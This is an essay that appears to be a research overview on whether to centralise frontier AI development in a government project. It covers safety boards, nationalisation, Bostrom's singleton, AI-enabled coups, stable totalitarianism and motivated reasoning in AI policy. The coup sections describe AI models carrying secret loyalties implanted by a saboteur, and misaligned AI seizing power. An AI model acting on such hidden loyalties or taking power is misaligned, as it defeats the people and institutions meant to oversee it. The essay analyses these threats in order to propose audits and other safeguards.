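Many of the details come from other dangerous work. For example, any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

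The project would have one clear advantage over competing companies because it could set a single standard for when to pause. No American rival could then gain by having a lower standard, though China still could.

Whether a single government project would be safer depends almost entirely on its safety board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal power to block training runs, and wants its members to be civilians who understand catastrophic risks from AI. The proposal is modeled on the safety board for American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. But it can only make recommendations, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has binding powers, is a closer match for the proposal.

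Even binding powers may not be enough if the president can replace the people who hold them. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June. An AI board would be telling the president to give up part of a lead over China, based on technical evidence that the public couldn't see. Congress could cut off the project's money, but only if it knew what the project was doing. During World War II, most of Congress didn't know what the Manhattan Project was, and Harry Truman learned the full story only after becoming president. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating this and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials.

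Outsiders would probably see less of a government project than they now see of the companies. METR could at least publish its main findings about Anthropic, but a secret government project might not allow the same.

Even if the safeguards worked, they would make the project slow. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed the rules would have to pause, possibly for a long time. If AI sped up research thirtyfold, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. This weakens the case for centralising in order to go faster. Most of these safeguards also don't need a centralised project. Congress could require private companies to make safety cases, protect whistleblowers and get a regulator's approval for training runs, and the companies would have less power than the president to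 ignore the regulator.

### Should the public own the companies?

The loudest calls for nationalisation in 2026 have come from people who distrust the companies' owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take the companies without paying their owners. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty, and added the point about payment after readers mistook the original column for a bailout plan.

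As evidence, Ackerman cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would have regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, and Ackerman objects to leaving smaller harms to the company. Ackerman also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Those are good reasons to take control away from the companies, but they don't show that the government would be more careful, which is what matters for existential risk.

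Schneier and Sanders (2026) rely on the companies' history in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. OpenAI's founders feared what Google and others would do with AI, and Anthropic's founders had similar fears, but the need to please investors changed both companies. If this happened to people who set out to be careful, replacing the managers won't solve the problem. A public owner might solve it because it wouldn't need to please investors, although it would need to please voters and generals.

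In his essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He objects that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, when companies would otherwise discover this by trial and error as they compete, and that political choices would slow innovation. He would deal with the dangers through broad taxes and general regulation.

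Slower innovation would matter to people who support a government project because they want to win a race, but it is hardly an objection for people who want AI to arrive later. They would still have reason to worry if political choices slowed safety research as much as everything else, or if officials backed a single technical approach that turned out to be dangerous.

David Sacks, who opposed Sanders's plan for public ownership, warned that a government that owned AI could use it to watch Americans and enforce ideological conformity (Fortune, 2026). He said the United States might then beat China but end up with a similar system.

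Ackerman favours the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* presents as a way to use state power against the industry. The act lets the government control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the government might, without formally nationalising any company, use the act to take most of the advanced chips and so prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

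The same law could make AI less safe. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Warren and Kim said that Congress didn't pass the act to let officials extort companies that refused to help with surveillance or "killer robots". Even if the government is given this power for the sake of safety, the next official may use it to remove safeguards.

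### How far have governments gone?

The dispute with Anthropic is the closest the United States has come to taking direct control of a leading AI company. When Amodei refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to Anthropic's AI, the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and Anthropic sued, according to GZERO Media (2026). Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution warned that a company that took a wrong step now faced either partial nationalisation or ruin. Such pressure gives the government influence over how it can use companies' AI, but it doesn't merge the companies or slow them down.

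The administration has been far more willing to buy shares. It holds stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and acquired them without congressional approval. In November 2026, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. Altman has offered a share of OpenAI, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and the White House hadn't talked about one. Sanders has introduced a bill for his 50% tax, which would apply to AI and robotics firms with receipts above $200 million, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*.

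Owning shares can also distort the government's judgement. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a stake in the teams. Chip exports already create this kind of conflict. Since January 2026, the government has taken an estimated 15–20% of the proceeds from approved sales of AI chips to China (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026), so it earns money from sales that could shorten the American lead. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would put any shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights, to keep politicians away from decisions about regulation. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the government would give up most of the control that people like Ackerman want.

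Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is so far a committee, though it sounds like the beginning of The Project. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump announced it on October 4, 2026 and put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It won't do AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Democrats have complained that Congress has given it no authority.

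Officials expect the Force to leave managing risk mainly to the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high". If this committee grew into a centralised project, its leader would start out much more clearly committed to winning than to pausing.

China's government has put more money into the industry but hasn't merged its leading developers either. It set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024 and a 60-billion-yuan AI fund in January 2025. It can also get a lot of influence from a small stake. In 2021, state-backed investors took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, while the American government's much larger stake in Intel came with no board seat. If the United States merged its laboratories, the Chinese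 state would already have a board seat in at least one of the companies it would need to merge in response.

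## Would concentrated power protect humanity or trap it?

If an American project built superintelligence first and the AI did exactly what its operators wanted, those operators might be more powerful than any government in history. Some writers think such power could be useful, because humanity may need an authority strong enough to stop anyone from destroying it. Others fear that the authority could itself deprive humanity of a good future, even if everyone survived.

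### The case for a single authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system or a set of self-enforcing global norms. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of the world it governs.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known reason for wanting concentrated power. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (technologies that both help and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

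Nuclear weapons could have been one if they had been easy to build. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. The physicists who discovered this could have kept quiet, but others would soon have found it too, and no government could have removed all glass and metal from circulation.

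The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from preparing illegal acts, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

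Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It would also have to cover every country, since a single one that refused could become a safe place to prepare an attack.

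The hypothesis could be true and still have little to do with existential risk. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade, and civilisation could recover from either. He mentions a stricter version for existential catastrophes, but he doesn't claim that even the weaker one is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

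### What American control of AI would provide

According to Bostrom, the hypothesis by itself gives no reason to insist on a world government. It would be enough, in theory, for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. That sounds like support for an American project, but controlling AI at home is very different from dominating the world. How much it would help depends on the danger:

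| Danger | What would prevent it | What a single American project would add |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Very reliable policing in every country | Tighter control of American models, but not of foreign ones |
| States gain by striking first | An authority able to disarm them | Little, unless it could compel other nuclear powers |
| Many people or firms each do a little harm for profit | Common rules that every country enforces | Little outside the United States |
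| A new technology has a hidden danger | Caution by the first to develop it, and by those who follow | A real benefit if the project is cautious and rivals don't rush in behind it |

Loss of control of AI resembles the last of these dangers most closely. Dealing with the others would take the power to compel China and Russia, which an American lead of a few months doesn't provide. Even superintelligence might not provide it if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. If he is wrong, trying to get that power could provoke an attack. Bostrom also points out that better control at home can make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

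The best argument for building such an authority early is that a government might have only hours or days between the publication of a dangerous discovery and its first use, while a surveillance system would take years to build. The system would have to be built beforehand and kept on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

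He also suggests narrower protections. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need a machine for making it. Such measures would protect against only some black balls, but they wouldn't require a merged AI project or a dominant superpower.

The trouble with a singleton is that it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. An authority that can defeat every terrorist and hostile state can probably also defeat voters, judges and reformers. Bostrom acknowledges that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

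### How a small group could take over

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could let a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. It identifies three dangers: AI that replaces the people a ruler now depends on, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Taking over a country has always required a lot of people to obey. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, largely because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A South Korean commander testified that, after the president declared martial law in December 2024, he didn't carry out an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber. AI-controlled armed drones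 would have obeyed both orders unless someone had designed them to refuse.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve a company or a government while working for one person or faction. Human plotters have to recruit accomplices one at a time, and any of them might go to the police, whereas one saboteur with access to training could corrupt every copy of a model at once. The saboteur might also corrupt the model's successors if the model helps build them.

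Exclusive access would give a few people a large advantage in planning, hacking and designing weapons before anyone else had AI good enough to stop them. It would also make secret loyalties easier to hide, because fewer outsiders could examine the systems. A centralised project would create this situation deliberately, but companies that keep their best models for internal use have already partly created it.

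A coup could also lead to loss of control of AI. A forum commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power itself, because they would have to trust the AI with weapons and institutions and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If that's right, an arrangement that makes coups more likely also raises the risk of losing control of AI, even if its engineers are careful.

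### Why earlier tyrannies ended

A coup is an existential catastrophe only if nobody can ever reverse it. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines why the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last and concludes that they could have lasted much longer.

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened because new leaders were less willing to keep killing. Caplan points out that these systems were most secure when millions of people were starving. Reform came later, when conditions were better, so poor performance probably doesn't explain why they failed.

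The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent these comparisons by cutting itself off from the world, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind them militarily. Caplan thinks no totalitarian state could avoid this dilemma while free countries existed. A totalitarian world government would avoid it, because it would have no rival countries to fall behind if it stagnated.

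AI might weaken each of these checks. A regime with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear military defeat. In a 2005 Econlib summary of the chapter, Caplan described the main technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He was thinking of brain scans to find secret doubters in the party, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs to keep a dictator alive. AI could be a simpler solution, because AI systems don't grow old and a ruler could instruct them to enforce the same policies for ever.

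AI could also remove the dilemma without a world government, by doing a country's research. A closed dictatorship falls behind because frightened, isolated people make poor scientists. If AI replaced the scientists, the dictatorship might stay closed and still keep up. The survival of free countries would then be less of a safeguard than it was in the twentieth century.

Better surveillance matters less in Caplan's account, because the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, similarly argues that the threat of revolution is a weak restraint on dictators. So replacing soldiers and officials with AI may do more to help someone win power than to help an established dictator keep it, although insiders' doubts matter most in both cases.

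Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. These are guesses, as he says, and they predate modern AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, using a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global dangers would end in tyranny.

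Caplan is confident partly because he believes AI won't produce a world government. Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent it from keeping the technology to itself for long enough. The short American lead over China suggests that he has been right so far. But if AI improved fast enough, a country might need a monopoly of only a few months.

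### Would a democracy stay democratic?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how an AGI project could come to rule the world without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide what the AI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that could run most of the economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. The board could then choose whether to give power back to other institutions.

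A democratic government like that of the United States might still use this power badly. Democratic leaders generally behave better than dictators, partly because of character and constitutional rules, but also because they need people to pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army. Even a selfish leader has to keep those people fairly content. A government whose AI did most of the work and the fighting would depend on its citizens much less. It might still hold elections, but its leaders could ignore the results at less risk to themselves.

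Holding such power is therefore a kind of state risk, which grows for as long as the arrangement lasts. If the chance that someone turns the project into a dictatorship were 0.5% a year (an invented figure), the risk would be about 10% over 20 years and 39% over a century. Ordinary democracies face a similar danger, but they can recover, as Spain, Greece and Chile did after military rule. A country whose dictator controlled the world's only superintelligence might not recover.

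Even if American democracy survived, about 96% of the world's people would have no vote in the country that dominated them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly argues that under a world government, people harmed by its policies couldn't "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

If one member of Forethought's proposed coalition of democracies became authoritarian, the others could resist. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, because AGI might otherwise let a country gain power by quickly creating new citizens, including digital ones. The members would also have to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, to give them less reason to attack it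 or steal its models.

Leaving out most of the world is harder to defend. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that replacing one ruler with an electorate of 100 million adds far more variety of moral views than extending the vote from there to all 8 billion people. That may be true, but the coalition would find it easiest to mistreat the people it left out. And 31% is high enough that a few member countries could easily elect someone who wanted to keep the power permanently.

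A fixed end date would limit how long the risk lasts. At 0.5% a year, the total risk over ten years is about 5%. But an end date works only if someone can make the project's leaders obey it, which is another reason to involve more than one government.

### Private companies by the same standard

Leaving AI to companies doesn't remove the danger of a coup. By default, a company's AI would obey either the chief executive or the board. Forethought notes that corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power and hasn't been tested for it. A chief executive with superintelligence might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board stayed in charge, ultimate power would belong to a small group of large shareholders.

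For this reason Forethought would rather have a government lead the first AGI project. But it thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has far more physical force and can monitor the company or take it over. A government project would combine the AI with the army from the start.

This protection would fail if the army used AI that was secretly loyal to the company. Nationalising the company might not help, because the same engineers would probably keep training the models, and officials could then add secret loyalties of their own.

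Independent companies can also restrain a government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in 2026, it acted somewhat like an officer who refuses an order. This check is unreliable because a government can threaten the company or use a competitor's AI, but a centralised project would remove it. By this standard, the most worrying form of private control is a monopoly created by a merger, because neither rivals nor voters could restrain it.

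### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

Extinction is permanent, but a dictatorship might not be. A regime with a constant 0.1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. For a regime to have a real chance of lasting for ever, its yearly chance of falling has to keep shrinking.

No regime has come close to making totalitarian rule permanent. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum overview, explains that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Another forum post, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, asked for any plausible account of how such a system could last more than a hundred generations. One reply suggested that a world government might use genetic engineering to make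 people more docile, and that mind-reading technology could make revolt nearly impossible.

Many tyrannies that AI could make possible would therefore be terrible but not existential. The thousand-year regime in Caplan's estimate might be one of them. But even a temporary tyranny could cause permanent harm. People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. People working on an AI project under such a regime might hide signs that its systems were escaping control. A world government that chose to stagnate would also stay exposed to the dangers of its level of technology.

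A permanent tyranny could be better or worse than extinction. Some of its subjects might have decent lives. Caplan mentions that even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, 75% of people were still alive after three years. He adds that drugs or genetic engineering might make later regimes less violent, because a docile population doesn't need terrorising. Yet he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

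Whether permanent tyranny would be better than extinction depends mainly on whether most lives under the regime would be worth living. If they would, even a permanent tyranny would preserve something that extinction destroys. If they would be full of fear and pain, the outcome would get worse with every century, and an advanced civilisation could last for a very large number of them. People who disagree about this could reasonably disagree about a centralised project, even if they agreed on how likely each outcome was.

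### Which safeguards fit which danger?

Having several projects is the usual remedy for concentrated power, but it addresses some of these dangers much better than others:

| Danger | Most useful safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Laws requiring AI to refuse illegal orders, with courts to interpret them | A coup may be over before a court can rule |
| Secret loyalties | Outside audits, and AI from several independent suppliers | Auditors may miss a well-hidden loyalty |
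| Exclusive access | Equally capable AI for the legislature, courts and auditors | More people could leak or misuse it |
| A regime that nobody can remove | Other countries with advanced AI of their own, and a fixed end date for any joint project | Countries may race, and leaders may refuse to step down |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. Using several suppliers helps because a saboteur would have to corrupt more than one company's models to control an army. It helps much less if every supplier works for the same official, or if all their models were trained on the same system's outputs.

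Congress and the president could share access to the same models while keeping them from everyone else, including terrorists. Congress could then use the models to examine a budget, a military plan or the project's own code. Bostrom proposes a similar arrangement for surveillance, which he calls "structured transparency". The system would operate only with permission from several independent parties, and each would see only the information it needed.

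AI could weaken the legislature's control of money, an old safeguard. A legislature can stop paying soldiers, but cutting off funds would do little to a project whose AI already ran its own factories and earned its own income. Courts have a similar problem, because they rely on officials to carry out their rulings. To keep these checks, a country would have to build them into its AI systems while it still depended on people to run the government.

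## How can one tell a sound argument from wishful thinking?

Many people who argue that faster AI or an American project would protect humanity stand to gain from one or the other. An engineer can keep a well-paid job, an investor can keep their shares, and an official can carry on with what the government already planned, each believing that this also protects humanity. Because they can accept this conclusion without giving up much, it deserves closer scrutiny, though it may still be correct.

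### Suspicious convergence

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor writing for people who try to do as much good as they can, called this pattern suspicious convergence. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera happens to be best for that too.

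Oliver might be right, but it would be quite a coincidence. Even if charities that do more for the arts also tend to do more for human welfare, the charity that does the most for one will rarely do the most for the other. Similarly, fit people tend to be good at both running and throwing, but the best sprinter is very unlikely to be the best discus thrower, partly because training for one event takes time from the other and partly because other talents and luck matter too.

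A single policy is more likely to be best for two goals when the goals are closely linked or there are few policies to choose from. If profit and safety were unrelated, the more profitable of two policies would also be safer half the time, but the most profitable of ten would be the safest only a tenth of the time. Both figures would be higher if safer policies tended to be more profitable.

The number of options an argument includes therefore matters. If the only choices are an American victory and a Chinese one, it's not surprising that the interests of American companies coincide with everyone's safety. Once regulation, export controls, a treaty and a pause are also possible, it is much more surprising if full speed is best for both the companies and safety. A company might have less to explain if it claimed only that its work is profitable and adds little danger, and not that its work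 is the best way to reduce the danger.

Lewis also sees a warning sign when a new belief ought to change someone's plans but doesn't. If the founder of an AI company becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone, one would expect the company to change what it does substantially. If the founder instead finds a new reason to carry on as before, the reason may be good, but it is also very convenient. Lewis admits to having made the same sort of argument for charities that fight global poverty.

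### Do people believe what they want to believe?

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but don't notice that they are mostly searching their memories for evidence on one side.

In one experiment, students saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected him to be their partner in a trivia game rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him did. Even his future opponents rated him above average, because they couldn't ignore the score. But compared with his future partners, they gave luck more of the credit and assumed that the average student knew more history.

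In another study, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described serious risks. Men showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that heavy consumers just started with different beliefs about caffeine.

When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, each group was harsher about the study that contradicted its view. Their complaints were reasonable, such as that the sample was small. Someone who finds real flaws in a model of AI races may be doing the same thing if they would have excused those flaws in a model with the opposite result.

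Moral views can also affect beliefs about facts. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) surveyed 1,567 visitors to a website about four controversial policies, according to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*. The more strongly people felt that teaching teenagers about condoms was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy, the less they believed that condoms worked. The link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger among people who had firm moral convictions or considered themselves well informed.

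A survey can't show which belief came first, so Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment, described in Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either right or wrong in itself, with no mention of its costs or benefits. People who read that it was wrong became more inclined to think that it killed innocent people and failed to prevent crime, while people who read that it was right moved the opposite way. Someone who feels that racing is reckless, or that slowing down is cowardly, may find it similarly easy to believe that the policy they object to wouldn't work.

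There is less evidence that wanting an event to happen makes people think it is more likely. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But some voters may have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was, and found the evidence "surprisingly thin" and the results mixed.

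Later studies have disagreed too. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) recruited 900 Americans before the 2016 election and showed them polling results suggesting that either Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton would win. People changed their forecasts more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, regardless of whom they had expected to win. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

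Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies and found no wishful optimism at all. They argue that statistics alone can explain a famous finding, that people think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 6% answer +3 and everyone else answers −1. The average answer is

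0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76,

which looks like optimism although nobody is mistaken.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that forecasts might be less biased than other judgements because people know that events may prove them wrong. That prospect hardly restrains anyone making claims about existential risk, since survivors couldn't tell whether speeding up AI had helped, and extinction would leave nobody to check. This makes such claims closer to the judgements in Kunda's review, for which the evidence of bias is stronger.

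The form of the question may also matter. Krizan and Windschitl report in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that desire affects predictions of an outcome and judgements of its likelihood differently. In later experiments with a basketball game and an endurance race, people's answers leaned more towards the contestant they liked when they were asked who would win than when they were asked for the chances. Asking how much a policy would change the risk may therefore produce less wishful answers than asking whether it would make the world safer.

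### Who gains from a race with China?

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what companies gained while making such arguments. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells software to armies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

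These companies clearly had a motive, but they could still have been sincere, and right. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and the Defense Department might have bought much of the same software without them. Transformer isn't neutral either. It discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, and the same foundation funded two research centres that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking about AI and China.

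Leopold Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. When Transformer wrote about the fund, it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is weak evidence that money shaped the argument, because he published first and anyone who really expected a boom in chips would want to invest in chips. But he now has a financial reason not to change his mind.

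### Predictions that help themselves come true

Another charge against Aschenbrenner is that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the race he predicts. The charge draws on securitisation, a theory from international relations which holds that an issue becomes a security threat when people with authority persuade others to treat it as one. For example, a country might well bomb a launch site across its border if a missile fired from there killed five of its people, but nobody would expect it to bomb a power station in the same place whose air pollution killed ten of them a year.

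Governments that think of AI the way they think of missiles may find it harder to share safety research or admit inspectors, and their rivals will see them preparing for a contest. The scholar Nathan Sears studied how great powers have dealt with threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer, and concluded that they tend to fail when they put national security ahead of humanity's security. *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

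These cases can't establish that the framing caused the failures. Governments may have cooperated on the ozone layer because industry could replace the harmful chemicals fairly cheaply and no country would lose a military advantage. If so, they had little reason to talk about national survival. China's ambitions also didn't originate with American warnings. In 2017, the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American alarm followed.

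The charge does affect how to judge the prediction, though. If American officials speed up because they expect a race, and China speeds up in response, Aschenbrenner's forecast will look correct even if China would otherwise have held back. Testing the forecast would require evidence of what China was planning before the Americans sped up.

People can also start to think that something is good because they think it's inevitable. Aschenbrenner kept these claims separate when he predicted a government project, but readers may not. One way to notice this mistake is to ask why anyone is campaigning for the outcome. Nobody needs to campaign for something that will happen regardless, so campaigners must think that some part of it is undecided, such as when it happens or who wins. They then need to argue that their preferred outcome would be better, not just that it is coming.

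### Wishful thinking about slowing down

Critics of acceleration can fool themselves too. Someone who is frightened of AI will want to believe that China would sign a treaty and that inspectors would catch anyone who cheated. They may also be tempted to think that a pause would protect jobs, artists and the climate as well as prevent extinction, which is Oliver's mistake applied to more goals. Lewis's example is the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste.

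People can have motives for pessimism as well as for optimism. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may avoid raising their hopes because they fear disappointment. Someone who predicts disaster can seem serious and brave, and an organisation that works on AI risk can raise money more easily if donors think the risk is high. Fear may also distort people's estimates. In two of their five studies, Harris and colleagues found that people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

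Some people might not consider wishful thinking a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. For example, an activist might feel a duty to believe that a treaty is possible, or a patriot to believe that America would use superintelligence well.

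### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Oliver's love of opera doesn't affect how many people an opera house helps. But it is a reason to trust his word less, and a simple calculation shows how much less.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that faster AI would make the world safer, and then hears an impartial expert endorse that claim. If such experts would endorse it 60% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false, the listener should now think the chance is about 43%. An investor in chip companies might endorse it 95% of the time when it was true and 90% when it was false, so hearing only the investor should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 21%.

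If the investor also produces a model, other people can check its steps as they would check anyone else's, although they should look especially hard for what it leaves out. Investors and engineers may know things that outsiders don't. To tell knowledge from bias, Lewis suggests checking whether insiders have predicted related events better than others have. Lewis also suggests comparing people who worked in the industry before they learned about the risks with people who learned about the risks first. If only the first group tends to conclude that the industry should hurry, bias is a likely explanation.

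### Some checks to try

Listing the weaknesses in one's own argument may help more than knowing about bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and randomly made each the plaintiff or the defendant. With no further instructions, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more on average than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle out of court. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune.

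Advocates could try the same exercise with AI policy, though it is much harder to judge than a lawsuit. Someone who wants a pause would have to write down that idle chips could accumulate, that less careful developers might carry on in secret, and that the world would stay exposed to other dangers in the meantime. An empty list would be a bad sign, because every policy in this debate has some effects that raise the risk and some that lower it.

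It also helps to say in advance what would change one's mind. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully if they expected to have to justify their views, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. Consider the argument that America must go faster to gain a lead it can use for safety. Trump says the country is ahead and has to stay ahead, while Wang warned in a letter that it could fall behind. If a large lead and a small lead are both reasons to hurry, no measurement of the lead can count against hurrying. An advocate could avoid this problem by naming a result that would, such as a company with a lead of several months discovering a dangerous capability and carrying on at full speed.

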